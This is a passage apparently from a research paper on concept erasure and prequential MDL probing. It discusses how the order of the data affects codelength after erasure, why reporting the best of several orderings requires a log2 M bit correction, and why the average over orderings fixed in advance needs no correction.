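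None of the erasure and debiasing studies described earlier reports measuring codelength over many orderings of one fixed dataset. Mendelson and Belinkov used five seeds and Orgad and colleagues used ten, but the fine-tuned model also changed with the seed, so the variation between seeds can't be attributed to order. Voita and Titov also checked five seeds, but on representations without erasure. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* shuffled each of its standard image datasets once and kept that order. We therefore know little about how large the order effect is after erasure, or how large a reversal results from fitting the eraser and computing the codelength on data from the same people.

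Trying many orderings is useful, but reporting only the best one isn't valid, because the ordering can itself reveal the labels. For example, someone who knows the labels could put all the men first. The receiver, who sees the representations in that order, would then need only about 13 bits to learn where the women begin.

Picking the best of 20 orderings fixed in advance is like reporting the best of 20 planned analyses, and requires a correction of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. *Rissanen Data Analysis* makes the same kind of correction, adding $\log_2 M$ bits for each block in which the sender picks the best of $M$ models.

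The average needs no such correction if the experimenter fixed the orderings in advance. An equal mixture of the codes for each ordering has a codelength no greater than their average, so the limit on chance savings also applies to the average. In the table, the average saving after erasure is 175 bits. If the labels were unrelated to the representations, the probability of saving at least that much would be at most $2^{-175}$.
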